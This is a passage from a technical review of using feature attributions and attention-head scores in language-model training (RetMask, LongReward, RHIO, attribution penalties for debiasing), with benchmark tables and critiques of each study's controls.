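| LIME | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.23 / 0.10 |

The plain gradient had the strongest bias in five of the six columns of results. With ModernBERT on full stops and commas, it was strongly biased towards the first token. Some methods were also biased towards particular words or punctuation marks. In the test with many punctuation marks, the plain gradient's distance from an even spread over the marks was 0.34 for BERT and 0.56 for ModernBERT. ModernBERT generally had weaker position biases than BERT but stronger word biases.

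Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the usual tests of faithfulness, did not reveal the problem. Both scores were close to zero for every method because deleting tokens hardly changes the output of a model that has learned nothing.

Preferences were smaller when the models had learned a real task. Kamp and colleagues trained them to recognise sentences that express causes, using texts of three sentences in all six orders. On causal texts, ModernBERT's distance from an even spread over the sentences was 0.01 with LIME and 0.11 with SHAP. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for 20 positions, but they suggest that the random task exaggerates the problem. Both experiments used classifiers and short inputs, so they don't show how large the preferences are in a language model with a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

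A position preference may partly reflect how the model actually works. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains how the architecture produces one. Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to itself and to all tokens before it. After one layer, the last token's vector draws a third of its content from each token. After two layers, it draws 61% from the first token, 28% from the middle one and 11% from the last, because the earlier vectors already contain content from the first token. But transformers also add each layer's input to its output, which preserves a token's own content. If this path carries half the weight in each layer, the shares after two layers become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token contributes least.

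Position encodings that favour recent tokens give the end of the prompt even more influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between the predicted and measured patterns was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for an earlier theory that left out the added inputs. A faithful attribution should therefore often show high scores at both ends of a prompt, and evening them out would make them less accurate.

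Either kind of preference can teach a model the wrong distance pattern. Suppose a ten-token prompt has one relevant token, in the middle, with a gradient of 1.5, and the other nine tokens have gradients of 0.5. The average is 0.6, so the rule that labels tokens with below-average gradients as noise correctly keeps the relevant token. But if the first token has a gradient of 12 because of its position, the average rises to 1.75, and the rule labels the relevant token as noise.

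A reward for attribution on distant tokens would have a similar weakness. The model could increase this reward by becoming more sensitive to the opening words of every prompt, without getting better at finding a clause in the middle. If attributions tend to concentrate on punctuation, the model could also be rewarded for attribution on distant full stops.

The gain in LongCE avoids this problem because it compares two contexts and never assigns scores to input positions. However, it does not identify where the useful text was. With $K = 4{,}096$, a fact 5,000 tokens back counts the same as one 30,000 tokens back, and a fact 3,000 tokens back does not count.

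A developer can test a gradient score before training on it by adapting the reordering experiment of Kamp and colleagues. The developer places the passage with the answer at different depths in the prompt and, at each depth, compares the passage's attribution with the drop in the answer's probability when the passage is removed. If both are smaller in the middle of the prompt, the model relies less on the passage there. If only the attribution is smaller, the score is inaccurate, and training on it would teach the model to rely on the wrong parts of the prompt.

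## Long-context training that contrasts a model with its retrieval heads switched off

Training can also use scores for parts of the model instead of parts of the prompt. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Youmi Ma and Naoaki Okazaki propose RetMask, which trains a model to produce its normal answers rather than those it generates with its retrieval heads switched off. RetMask raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on a broad long-context benchmark from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens. Training with the same number of other heads switched off instead produced about a third of that gain.

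### Scoring an attention head

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head has its own attention weights over the earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, a separate project from LongAttn, looked for heads that copy. They ran the needle-in-a-haystack test and recorded every head's attention while the model wrote its answer. A head copies a needle token if its highest attention weight falls on a token inside the needle and the model is writing that same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copied, the head's retrieval score is

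$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies 3 of the needle's 10 tokens scores 0.3. A token counts as copied only if it gets the head's highest attention weight, so the right token doesn't count if it gets 45% of the head's attention and the first token of the prompt gets 50%.

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten depths. They call a head a retrieval head if its average is at least 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Head scores before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.8, so retrieval heads seem to form during the original training.

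This component attribution records where a head attends, which does not prove that the output depends on the head. Switching heads off tests whether it does. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50%. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered F1 by up to 23%, while masking other heads had no significant effect.

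The score counts only verbatim copying as retrieval. If a contract mentions a "late fee" and the model writes "penalty", a head that found the right clause gets no credit. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) raises this objection and adds that heads found by copying do not generalise well to other domains.

### Making an impaired copy

RetMask has four steps:

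1. Compute the retrieval score of every head and select those above a threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a threshold of 0.1 selects 40 of the 1,024 heads.
2. Copy the model and set to zero the weights that carry the selected heads' output to the rest of the network.
3. For each user prompt $x$, sample a response $y_w$ from the intact model and a response $y_l$ from the impaired copy.
4. Train the intact model with DPO to prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$.

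The DPO loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The two models are identical at first, so the loss starts at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of $y_w$ and halving that of $y_l$ lowers the loss to 0.63.

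The retrieval score appears nowhere in this loss. It only determines which heads to mask before training begins, so no gradient passes through it.

Unlike LongCE, RetMask doesn't need long documents for training. Ma and Okazaki used about 294,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The prompts average 64 tokens and the responses 495. Even short prompts contain details to copy. In one, the user asks for an introduction to Chengdu Push Biotechnology Co., Ltd and gives its street address. The model shortened the company's name to "Chengdu" and got the street name wrong when its retrieval heads were masked, but it reproduced both when 40 other heads were masked instead.

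The method does not check that the preferred response is correct. In another of the published examples, a multiple-choice question about two tables in a network router, the intact model chooses a wrong answer and keeps it, while the impaired copy changes its answer twice. DPO then trains the model towards the consistent wrong answer, which may teach it to keep track of its own reasoning but does not improve its knowledge of routers.

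### The HELMET benchmark

The main test of RetMask is *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers seven categories at five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven category scores.

| Category | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find a planted fact or key, often among similar ones | Share of answers that contain the right string |
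| Retrieved passages | Answer a factual question from passages that mostly lack the answer | Share of answers that contain the right string |
| Citation | Answer a question and cite the supporting passages | Average of correctness and citation quality |
| Re-ranking | List the ten most relevant passages in order | NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages come first |
| Many examples | Learn to classify texts from labelled examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
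| Long documents | Answer questions about books and scripts | Accuracy, word overlap or GPT-4o's rating |
| Summarisation | Summarise novels and legal documents | GPT-4o's rating |

Yen and colleagues built the benchmark partly because simple needle tests are poor predictors of other long-context skills. Most models scored either nearly perfectly or nearly zero on the original needle test, so it could not distinguish between them. The poor prediction matters for RetMask because it chooses its heads with a needle test but aims to improve the other skills.

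Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts from low scores on citation and re-ranking in long contexts. Yen and colleagues found that its citation score fell from 36.3 at 8,000 tokens to 2.9 at 128,000, and its re-ranking score fell from 67.0 to 14.0, though it still scored 95.2 on recall at 128,000 tokens. At that length, GPT-4o scored 44.3 on citation and 50.0 on re-ranking.

### What the controls leave of the gain

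Ma and Okazaki ran four controls that change the source of the rejected response. In the first, a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, writes it. In the second, the intact model writes both responses and a separate model judges which is worse. The third masks 40 heads drawn from the non-retrieval heads, and the fourth masks 40 drawn from all heads. These last two are nearly the same, because a random draw from all heads would include fewer than two retrieval heads on average.

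The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 128,000 tokens, with a column for each source of rejected responses.

| Category | No training | Smaller model | Judged worse | Non-retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked | RetMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 46.40 | 47.53 | 46.05 | 47.19 | 47.04 | 48.68 |
| Recall | 95.13 | 94.19 | 93.56 | 96.69 | 96.38 | 95.44 |
| Retrieved passages | 58.58 | 60.83 | 59.50 | 59.00 | 59.29 | 59.71 |
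| Citation | 3.09 | 4.22 | 3.72 | 3.45 | 3.88 | 5.25 |
| Re-ranking | 13.73 | 13.44 | 12.47 | 11.38 | 10.79 | 18.16 |
| Many examples | 83.80 | 83.76 | 83.36 | 84.28 | 83.52 | 84.92 |
| Long documents | 42.69 | 43.15 | 39.26 | 40.93 | 41.32 | 43.84 |
| Summarisation | 27.81 | 33.12 | 30.48 | 34.62 | 34.10 | 33.45 |

RetMask gained 2.28 points. Masking non-retrieval heads instead gained 0.79 points, so about a third of the improvement did not depend on masking the retrieval heads. Using a smaller model with no masking gained 1.13 points, about half the improvement.

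The results by category are more favourable to retrieval heads. RetMask's largest gain was 5.6 points, on summarisation, but masking non-retrieval heads raised that score by 6.8. In the other six categories, RetMask raised the average by 1.7 points, while masking non-retrieval heads lowered it by 0.2. Most of RetMask's advantage over that control comes from re-ranking, where RetMask raised the score by 4.4 points and the control lowered it by 2.4.

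The citation score rose by 70%, from 3.09 to 5.25, but that is still very poor for a model that scores 36 with short prompts. Recall, the category closest to the needle test that defines retrieval heads, hardly improved. It had little room to rise, but both masking controls scored higher on it than RetMask.

RetMask also did best at the shorter lengths, except for a tie with the smaller-model control at 32,000 tokens. Its gain over the untrained model was 2.1 points at 8,000 tokens, 2.8 at 16,000, 1.1 at 32,000 and 1.5 at 64,000. Since the gain does not grow with length, RetMask may make the model better at using both short and long prompts.

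Each of these scores comes from a single training run, but Ma and Okazaki repeated the comparison with prompts from WildChat, another collection of conversations. RetMask scored 48.83 overall, including 6.10 on citation and 19.27 on re-ranking, and the best control scored 47.34. RetMask's advantage is therefore unlikely to be the result of a lucky run. However, both comparisons use the same benchmark, and Ma and Okazaki chose the masking threshold based on scores from that benchmark. For Llama, thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10 differed by only about half a point on a version of the benchmark that measures word overlap instead of using GPT-4o as a judge.

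A more serious problem is that the masking controls match the number of heads masked but not the resulting damage to the model. Ma and Okazaki masked increasing numbers of Llama's top retrieval heads and tested it on the MATH-500 mathematics problems. Accuracy declined noticeably with 30 to 50 heads masked and fell below 10% beyond 60. Masking 40 other heads probably harms the model less, which would make the rejected responses more like the preferred ones and leave DPO with less to learn from. A stricter control would mask enough non-retrieval heads to cause the same drop on MATH-500.

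The contrast between responses seems necessary. When Ma and Okazaki trained Llama on the preferred responses alone with an ordinary loss, its score at 128,000 tokens fell to 37.34. They suggest that a model gets little signal from its own responses. That would explain why the score didn't improve, but not why it fell by nine points. Ordinary fine-tuning on short conversations apparently harmed the model in a way that DPO did not.

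### Weaker results on Qwen3 and Olmo-3

Ma and Okazaki also trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, which both write out their reasoning before answering. They used a threshold of 0.05 for both models. Olmo-3 accepts at most 64,000 tokens.

| Model and prompt length | No training | Smaller model | Non-retrieval heads masked | RetMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8,000 | 53.20 | 52.52 | 53.02 | 53.77 |
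| Qwen3, 16,000 | 50.16 | 49.81 | 50.28 | 50.61 |
| Qwen3, 32,000 | 49.89 | 48.71 | 48.67 | 50.34 |
| Qwen3, 64,000 | 45.44 | 46.67 | 46.79 | 46.79 |
| Qwen3, 128,000 | 44.73 | 45.51 | 45.48 | 45.62 |
| Olmo-3, 8,000 | 46.53 | 45.26 | 45.54 | 47.07 |
| Olmo-3, 16,000 | 45.83 | 44.44 | 44.65 | 45.19 |
| Olmo-3, 32,000 | 42.41 | 42.60 | 42.95 | 42.68 |
| Olmo-3, 64,000 | 35.07 | 33.92 | 34.22 | 35.07 |

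RetMask improved Qwen3 at every length, but at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens the controls did almost as well. At 128,000 tokens, masking random heads scored slightly higher than RetMask, with 45.86 against 45.62. The 45.86 is doubtful, because an appendix lists the same run at 45.37, beside seven category scores that average 44.89. The main results also show the model trained with random masking improving by two points between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, while every other version of Qwen3 gets worse.

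Another experiment favours RetMask slightly more clearly. Ma and Okazaki trained Qwen3, with its written reasoning turned off, on Guru-RL-92K, a set of difficult problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. On the cheaper version of the benchmark at 128,000 tokens, RetMask scored 41.59, random masking 41.00, non-retrieval masking 40.54 and the untrained model 40.62.

RetMask had almost no effect on Olmo-3. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to how each model distributes retrieval among its heads. In Llama, a small group of heads has much higher retrieval scores than the rest. Masking them badly damages retrieval, so the responses of the masked and unmasked models differ in a way that is useful for training. In Olmo-3, retrieval is spread over more heads, and the unmasked ones can compensate.

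This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three models, and they differ in more than their retrieval heads. For example, Llama is the only one that does not write out its reasoning. Measuring how much long-context performance each model loses when its retrieval heads are masked would test the explanation more directly. Masking can also damage a model too much. Gemma-3-12B could not write fluent text without its retrieval heads, so Ma and Okazaki left it out, and their results stop at 8 billion parameters.

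### Changes inside the model

After RetMask training, the average retrieval score of Llama's heads rose from 0.017 to 0.020. The 40 heads that Ma and Okazaki had masked in the impaired copy gained 0.051 on average, while the others gained 0.001. The masked heads make up 4% of the heads but account for about two thirds of the increase. Qwen3's average rose only from 0.020 to 0.021.

This rise in retrieval scores is better evidence than a drop in attribution after training with an attribution penalty, because the loss does not include retrieval scores. Random variation is also an unlikely cause, since heads selected for their high scores should, if anything, score lower when measured again. But Ma and Okazaki do not report head scores for the controls, so DPO on other rejected responses might have raised them too.

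Training lowered Llama's scores in coding, mathematics and general knowledge by only one to three points. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, rose from 25% to 33%. Ma and Okazaki attribute the rise to better retrieval of the model's own intermediate results. However, the starting score is no better than guessing, and without GPQA scores for the controls, it is impossible to tell whether retrieval contributed to the rise.

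### An AI judge instead of an impaired copy

A developer can also choose preference pairs by scoring the answers. In *LongReward*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question about a document of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. A large language model, GLM-4, rated each answer from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, logic, completeness and support from the document. The answers with the highest and lowest average ratings became the pair for DPO.

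The judge rates support by splitting the answer into statements and comparing each with the five most relevant short passages. A fully supported statement counts as 1, a partly supported one as 0.5 and an unsupported one as 0. An answer with six fully supported statements, one partly supported and one unsupported scores $10 \times 6.5/8 \approx 8.1$.

LongReward raised a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's average score on long-context tasks from 55.0 to 59.9. Training the model to prefer GLM-4's answers to its own raised the score to 56.2. LongReward's judge therefore contributed more than a contrast between a strong and a weak model, much as retrieval heads did in the RetMask experiments.

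The test conditions differ too much to compare this gain directly with RetMask's. Zhang and colleagues trained their own fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on LongBench and a related set of 50 questions, whereas Ma and Okazaki trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on HELMET. In both projects, the model being trained generated its own pairs, which seems to help slightly. On the cheaper version of HELMET at 128,000 tokens, Qwen3 rose from 40.62 to 41.34 with its own RetMask pairs, but only to 40.71 with pairs generated by Llama.

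RetMask's clearest advantage over LongReward is that it requires fewer resources. Finding the retrieval heads takes two GPU hours and generating Llama's responses takes 12, and the method needs neither long documents nor a judge to read them.

### Teaching a model to recognise unsupported answers

A year earlier, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) used masked retrieval heads to create training data in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*. Their term "contextual faithfulness" means that the documents in the prompt support what the model writes, which is different from the faithfulness of an attribution.

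In Llama-2-7B-Chat, masking the top 100 retrieval heads lowered the average support score from 80.1 to 35.9, while masking 100 other heads lowered it to 77.1. The 13B and 70B models showed the same pattern. The much smaller drop from masking other heads also supports the concern about RetMask's controls.

Their method, RHIO, trains on the bad answers as well as the good ones. A special token at the start tells the model which kind to write. After training, the model computes its next-token scores with each token and combines them:

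$$(1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{supported}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{unsupported}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

Suppose an invented detail scores 2.0 in the supported mode and 3.0 in the unsupported mode, while a detail from the documents scores 1.9 and 1.0. The invented detail scores slightly higher in the supported mode alone. When the two modes are combined, the detail from the documents scores higher, with 2.08 against 1.80.

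The table gives average support on five sets of questions, in per cent.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers only | 72.98 | 74.40 |
| Good and bad answers | 80.03 | 80.42 |
| Good and bad answers, combined scores | 82.35 | 83.77 |

GPT-4o scored 82.33, so the 7B model matched it and the 13B model did slightly better. The better-supported answers may also have left more out. On one set of questions, the 7B model covered 42.1% of the reference answer's claims, down from 47.9%. However, human annotators rated the 13B model's answers as more complete than those of the model trained only on good answers (3.8 against 3.2 out of 5).

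These experiments did not test long contexts, since the documents average a few hundred words per question and training inputs were limited to 2,048 tokens. The good answers also came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the bad ones from the masked Llama-2 models, so the special tokens might partly have taught the model to distinguish a stronger model's output from a weaker one's. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence against this, because training helped less when they instead asked Llama-2 chat models to write unsupported answers. But they masked random heads only in the preliminary measurements, not to create training data, so they did not test whether bad answers produced that way would have worked as well.

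## Whether attributions stay faithful after a model is trained on them

When an attribution penalty lowers the score on a group name, there are three possible explanations, and the score alone is not enough to tell which is right. The model may have stopped using the name. It may still use the name in a way the attribution no longer detects. Or the attribution method may have become less informative about the model in general, so that its scores on other words are unreliable too.

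### Telling the outcomes apart

Before training, the classifier gave "My neighbour is Muslim and teaches chemistry" a 0.80 probability of being toxic, and the attribution on "Muslim" was 0.50. Suppose a penalty lowers that attribution to 0.02. A counterfactual swap directly measures how much the model still depends on the word. If the probability is now 0.30 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Christian" and 0.29 with "Jewish", individual unfairness is only 0.015, and the model has almost stopped using the word in this sentence. If the three probabilities are 0.78, 0.35 and 0.53, individual unfairness is 0.34, about the same as the 0.35 before training, and the low attribution is misleading. The shortcut model whose gradient is zero at every training point shows that this second case is possible.

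The swap does not test whether the attribution method still works on other words, so the developer also needs to check words that the penalty did not cover. Suppose removing "vermin" from an abusive comment lowers its toxicity score from 0.95 to 0.30. If the penalised method gave "vermin" a high attribution before training and gives it 0.03 now, the method has become less informative in general.

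A held-out attribution method, one not used in training, provides further evidence. Training does not directly lower its scores, so if it gives "Muslim" a high score while the penalised method gives it a low one, this suggests that the model still uses the word. The held-out method also scores every other word, so it can show whether the model now relies on "mosque" instead.

| What happened | Swapping the group name | Penalised attribution | Held-out attribution |
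|---|---|---|---|
| The model stopped using the name | Little effect | Low on the name, accurate on other words | Low on the name |
| The model still uses the name, but the score no longer shows it | Large effect | Low on the name, accurate on other words | High on the name |
| The method became less informative in general | Little or large effect | Inaccurate on other words too | Agrees with the swap |

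The last column assumes that the held-out method works, and disagreement between two methods is weak evidence by itself. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely et al. found low agreement between all the attribution methods they compared on a transformer, including LIME, integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP. The developer should therefore check whether the two methods disagree more after training than before.

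Haque, Xu and Yuan (2024) distinguish direct bias, where a model relies on identity words, from indirect bias, where it relies on contexts associated with them. The swap tests only for direct bias, because replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in a comment that also mentions a mosque leaves the mosque in place. The swap is also no longer an independent test if the developer trained the model on swapped copies of comments.

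### Errors that were there from the start

Attributions can also be wrong about models that were not trained on them. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, built image datasets in which they knew what an accurate model had to use. They randomly labelled photographs of two similar bird species and altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring it or shifting its hue. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a classifier could do better than chance only by detecting the alteration.

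Seventy of the 100 classifiers reached a test accuracy above 95%. Nearly all the attribution for these classifiers should have fallen on the region that the alteration covers. Zhou and colleagues counted the same region in unaltered images too, because a model can use the absence of a watermark as evidence. None of the five methods they tested (the gradient, a smoothed gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed close to 100% of the attribution in that region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

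This measure is strict because it sums absolute scores over about 50,000 pixels, including faint noise. A share of 69% means a pixel outside the region received, on average, roughly 30% as much attribution as one inside it. A person might still spot the watermark on such a map, but the noise would also affect a training loss.

Even when training doesn't target attributions, they can miss what a model uses, and targeting them adds another way for them to fail. *You shouldn’t trust me* (Dimanov et al., 2020) showed that a model can have low attribution on a sensitive feature and still use it.

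### An audit of penalised BERT models

Wang and colleagues checked whether attributions had stayed faithful in their own debiased models. They repeated their bias detection test on BERT classifiers that they had trained with attribution penalties on racial group names and selected for low individual unfairness. The test correlates the attribution on the group name with the effect of swapping the group.

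The table gives the correlation for ordinary BERT and the change Wang and colleagues report for the debiased models. Attention rollout and attention flow are two ways of combining attention weights across layers.

| Attribution | Correlation, ordinary BERT | After training with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion without sign | 0.66 | Little change or a gain |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | Little change or a gain |
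| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | Little change or a gain |
| DeepLift, L2 | 0.50 | Little change or a gain |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.49 | Little change or a gain |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | Little change or a gain |
| DeepLift, mean | 0.06 | Little change or a gain |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | Lower after gradient-based penalties |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | Lower after gradient-based penalties |
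| Attention | 0.62 | Much lower, most of all after attention penalties |
| Attention rollout | 0.59 | Much lower, most of all after attention penalties |
| Attention flow | 0.47 | Much lower, most of all after attention penalties |

In Appendix L, Wang and colleagues conclude that occlusion and the L2 versions of the gradient, gradient times input, and DeepLift still work well on the debiased models. The mean versions of the gradient and DeepLift also changed little, but their correlations were only 0.06 to begin with.

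Attention was one of the best methods for detecting bias in ordinary BERT but became one of the least dependable after training. This is probably because once the vector for "neighbour" contains information about "Muslim", a later layer can attend less to "Muslim" and still receive that information through "neighbour". Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

An attribution's correlation with individual unfairness can fall even when the attribution is no less accurate, because debiasing reduces individual unfairness and smaller differences are harder to detect. For example, if the correlation is 0.62 and the spread of individual unfairness halves while the noise in the attribution stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.37. This cannot fully explain the fall for attention, because occlusion's correlation held up in the same models, with the same narrower spread.

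The audit measured whether attributions rank a model's predictions correctly, not whether a low score means low bias. For example, three comments might have individual unfairness of 1, 5 and 20 percentage points and attributions of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60. If training divides every attribution by ten and leaves the unfairness unchanged, the correlation between the two stays the same. But a developer who investigates scores above 0.10 would catch two of the comments before training and none afterwards.

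This reconciles the audit with the earlier result of Dimanov and colleagues. Wang and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because Dimanov's team looked only at the size of attributions, not at how they relate to fairness. Both findings can hold for the same model because the scores on a sensitive word can be misleadingly low overall and still be highest where the bias is worst.

The audit covers one model, BERT, and one type of bias in one dataset. It also has no run that penalises random words, so it can't show whether attention lost its value because the penalty targeted group names or because any penalty on attention weights would have this effect.

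### Faithfulness scores as a guide to choosing a method

The attribution method with the best faithfulness scores is not necessarily the best one for a bias audit. Comprehensiveness did not predict which attributions detected bias well in ordinary BERT, and in Appendix I, Wang and colleagues report no clear link for sufficiency or for Qwen3-4B either. For example, with Qwen3-4B, the mean version of integrated gradients had a higher comprehensiveness than the L2 version (14.21 compared with 12.33) but correlated less with individual unfairness (0.04 compared with 0.25). One reason is that masking "Muslim" can affect the output differently from replacing it with "Christian".

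Their scores support this conclusion for BERT, where the rank correlation between comprehensiveness and bias detection across the 15 attribution variants is −0.04. For Qwen3-4B, however, it is a moderate 0.56. The correlation between sufficiency and bias detection is about 0.2 in both models. These figures are rough because many of the variants are closely related, but they suggest that faithfulness may be a better guide for generative models than Wang and colleagues conclude. It is still safer to test a method on the task it will perform, by comparing its scores with the effects of swaps on a sample of comments.

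Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness only on models without attribution penalties. Repeating the measurement on the debiased models would show whether attention also lost comprehensiveness. If it did, that would suggest attention scores had become less informative in general, not only misleading on group names.

### Training that may improve attributions

Some training methods are designed to make attributions more faithful. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, use the gradient to find the features that matter least to the model, mask them, and train the model to give the same output without them:

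$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde X$ is the input with the low-gradient features masked, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two predictions differ. For text, the method replaces each low-gradient word with the nearest earlier high-gradient word. It uses no feature annotations, and the loss does not penalise the gradient directly.

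Ismail and colleagues tested the method on text with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads words in sequence. The table lists the plain gradient's scores under ordinary training first, then under saliency-guided training. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. The FEVER task is to check claims against sources, and the e-SNLI task is to identify how two sentences relate.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sufficiency, random words |
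|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.200 → 0.240 | 0.042 → 0.013 | 0.294 |
| FEVER | 0.007 → 0.008 | 0.012 → 0.011 | 0.003 |
| e-SNLI | 0.117 → 0.126 | 0.420 → 0.387 | 0.366 |

The improvement is clear on the film reviews. On the other two datasets, comprehensiveness improves slightly, and randomly chosen words still have better sufficiency than the words with the highest gradients. Ismail and colleagues suggest that cutting a short text down to very few words may confuse the model.

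The improvement in sufficiency is also weaker evidence than it looks, because training teaches the model to keep its prediction when low-gradient words are removed, and the sufficiency test removes the same kind of words. Comprehensiveness is a more independent test, because training never removes the high-gradient words. But it can improve because the model relies on fewer words after training (in the extreme case, only "Muslim"), which makes them easier for any attribution method to find.

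In tests on synthetic time series, the effect of saliency-guided training depended on the type of network. Ismail and colleagues scored six attribution methods on precision and recall in finding known informative features. The training improved 11 of the 12 scores with a convolutional network but lowered nine of the 12 with a transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, studied adversarial training, which teaches an image classifier to keep its prediction when someone alters the pixels slightly in the most damaging way. This training doesn't use attributions at all, but it changes them. For a one-layer model $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, they show that moving from $x$ to a nearby input $x'$ changes the gradient by at most

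$$\sup_z |H''(z)|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

The gradient is therefore stable when the function bends gently and the weights are small.

Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. They used FMNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNette (larger ones), and measured several properties of the gradient maps:

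- Sparsity is high when a few pixels hold most of the attribution.
- Output-side instability is the change in the map relative to the change in the network's output when the input changes slightly.
- Faithfulness is based on how fast accuracy falls as the highest-scoring pixels disappear, and higher is better.

Each cell gives the results for the three kinds of training in that order.

| Dataset | Accuracy, % | Sparsity | Output-side instability | Faithfulness |
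|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable when the input was noisy, but it increased output-side instability on all three datasets. In the table, blurring reversed this increase only partly, and hardly at all on CIFAR-10, although Bhusal and colleagues say that it restores stability. Faithfulness stayed about the same or improved slightly, except on ImageNette with blurring, where it improved more.

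The loss of output-side stability may be less serious than it sounds, because the measure divides the change in the attribution map by the change in the output. Suppose that before training, a small change to the input altered the map by 10 units and the output by 5, and that after training it alters them by 8 and 2. The ratio doubles from 2 to 4 even though the map has become more stable.

In a study with 65 graduate students, average trust in the model's classification was 2.02 out of 5 with ordinary training, 3.08 with adversarial training, and 3.14 with both adversarial training and blurring. The students saw images from FMNIST and CIFAR-10, where the more trusted models were about ten percentage points less accurate. Clearer maps increased the students' trust but were a poor guide to which classifier deserved it.

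Neither study measures what happens when training penalises attributions on chosen words. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* comes closer. It adds a loss that makes a transformer's attention weights match the words human annotators highlighted, and reports explanations that are 2.4 times better than current baselines and more faithful. Its measures of explanation quality include the overlap between the model's highlighted words and the annotators', which the loss trains for directly. Given Wang and colleagues' results with attention, a claim of greater faithfulness needs support from a method that training did not target.

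### How the risk differs between routes into training

Wang and colleagues audited only penalties, and Ismail and colleagues audited only altered inputs, so ranking the three ways of using attributions in training by risk requires some inference.

Penalties carry the highest risk, because the optimiser can change the attribution directly. The best direct evidence also concerns penalties. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the damage depended on the method. An occlusion penalty should be harder to satisfy without a real change in the model than an attention penalty, because occlusion compares actual outputs. But a classifier could still learn to treat the mask token like the word "Muslim". Occluding "Muslim" would then leave the output unchanged, but replacing it with "Christian" would still change it. This possibility is theoretical, and the audit did not report it.

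Using attributions to select or alter training data should be less risky, because no gradient flows through the scores. Ismail and colleagues' results fit this expectation for some networks but not for transformers. Recomputing the attributions throughout training probably increases the risk, because the model's early mistakes then affect which features it sees later.

Rewards and preference pairs should put the least pressure on the trained model's own attributions when the scores come from a frozen judge or from a fixed set of attention heads. The closest evidence is Wehner and Fritz's comparison, which slightly favoured DPO over a penalty but measured toxicity probes rather than attributions. A reward calculated from the trained model's own attributions would be riskier. Although no gradient would flow through the scores, training would still favour any behaviour that raised them, even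 if it made them less accurate.

### Keeping one method out of training

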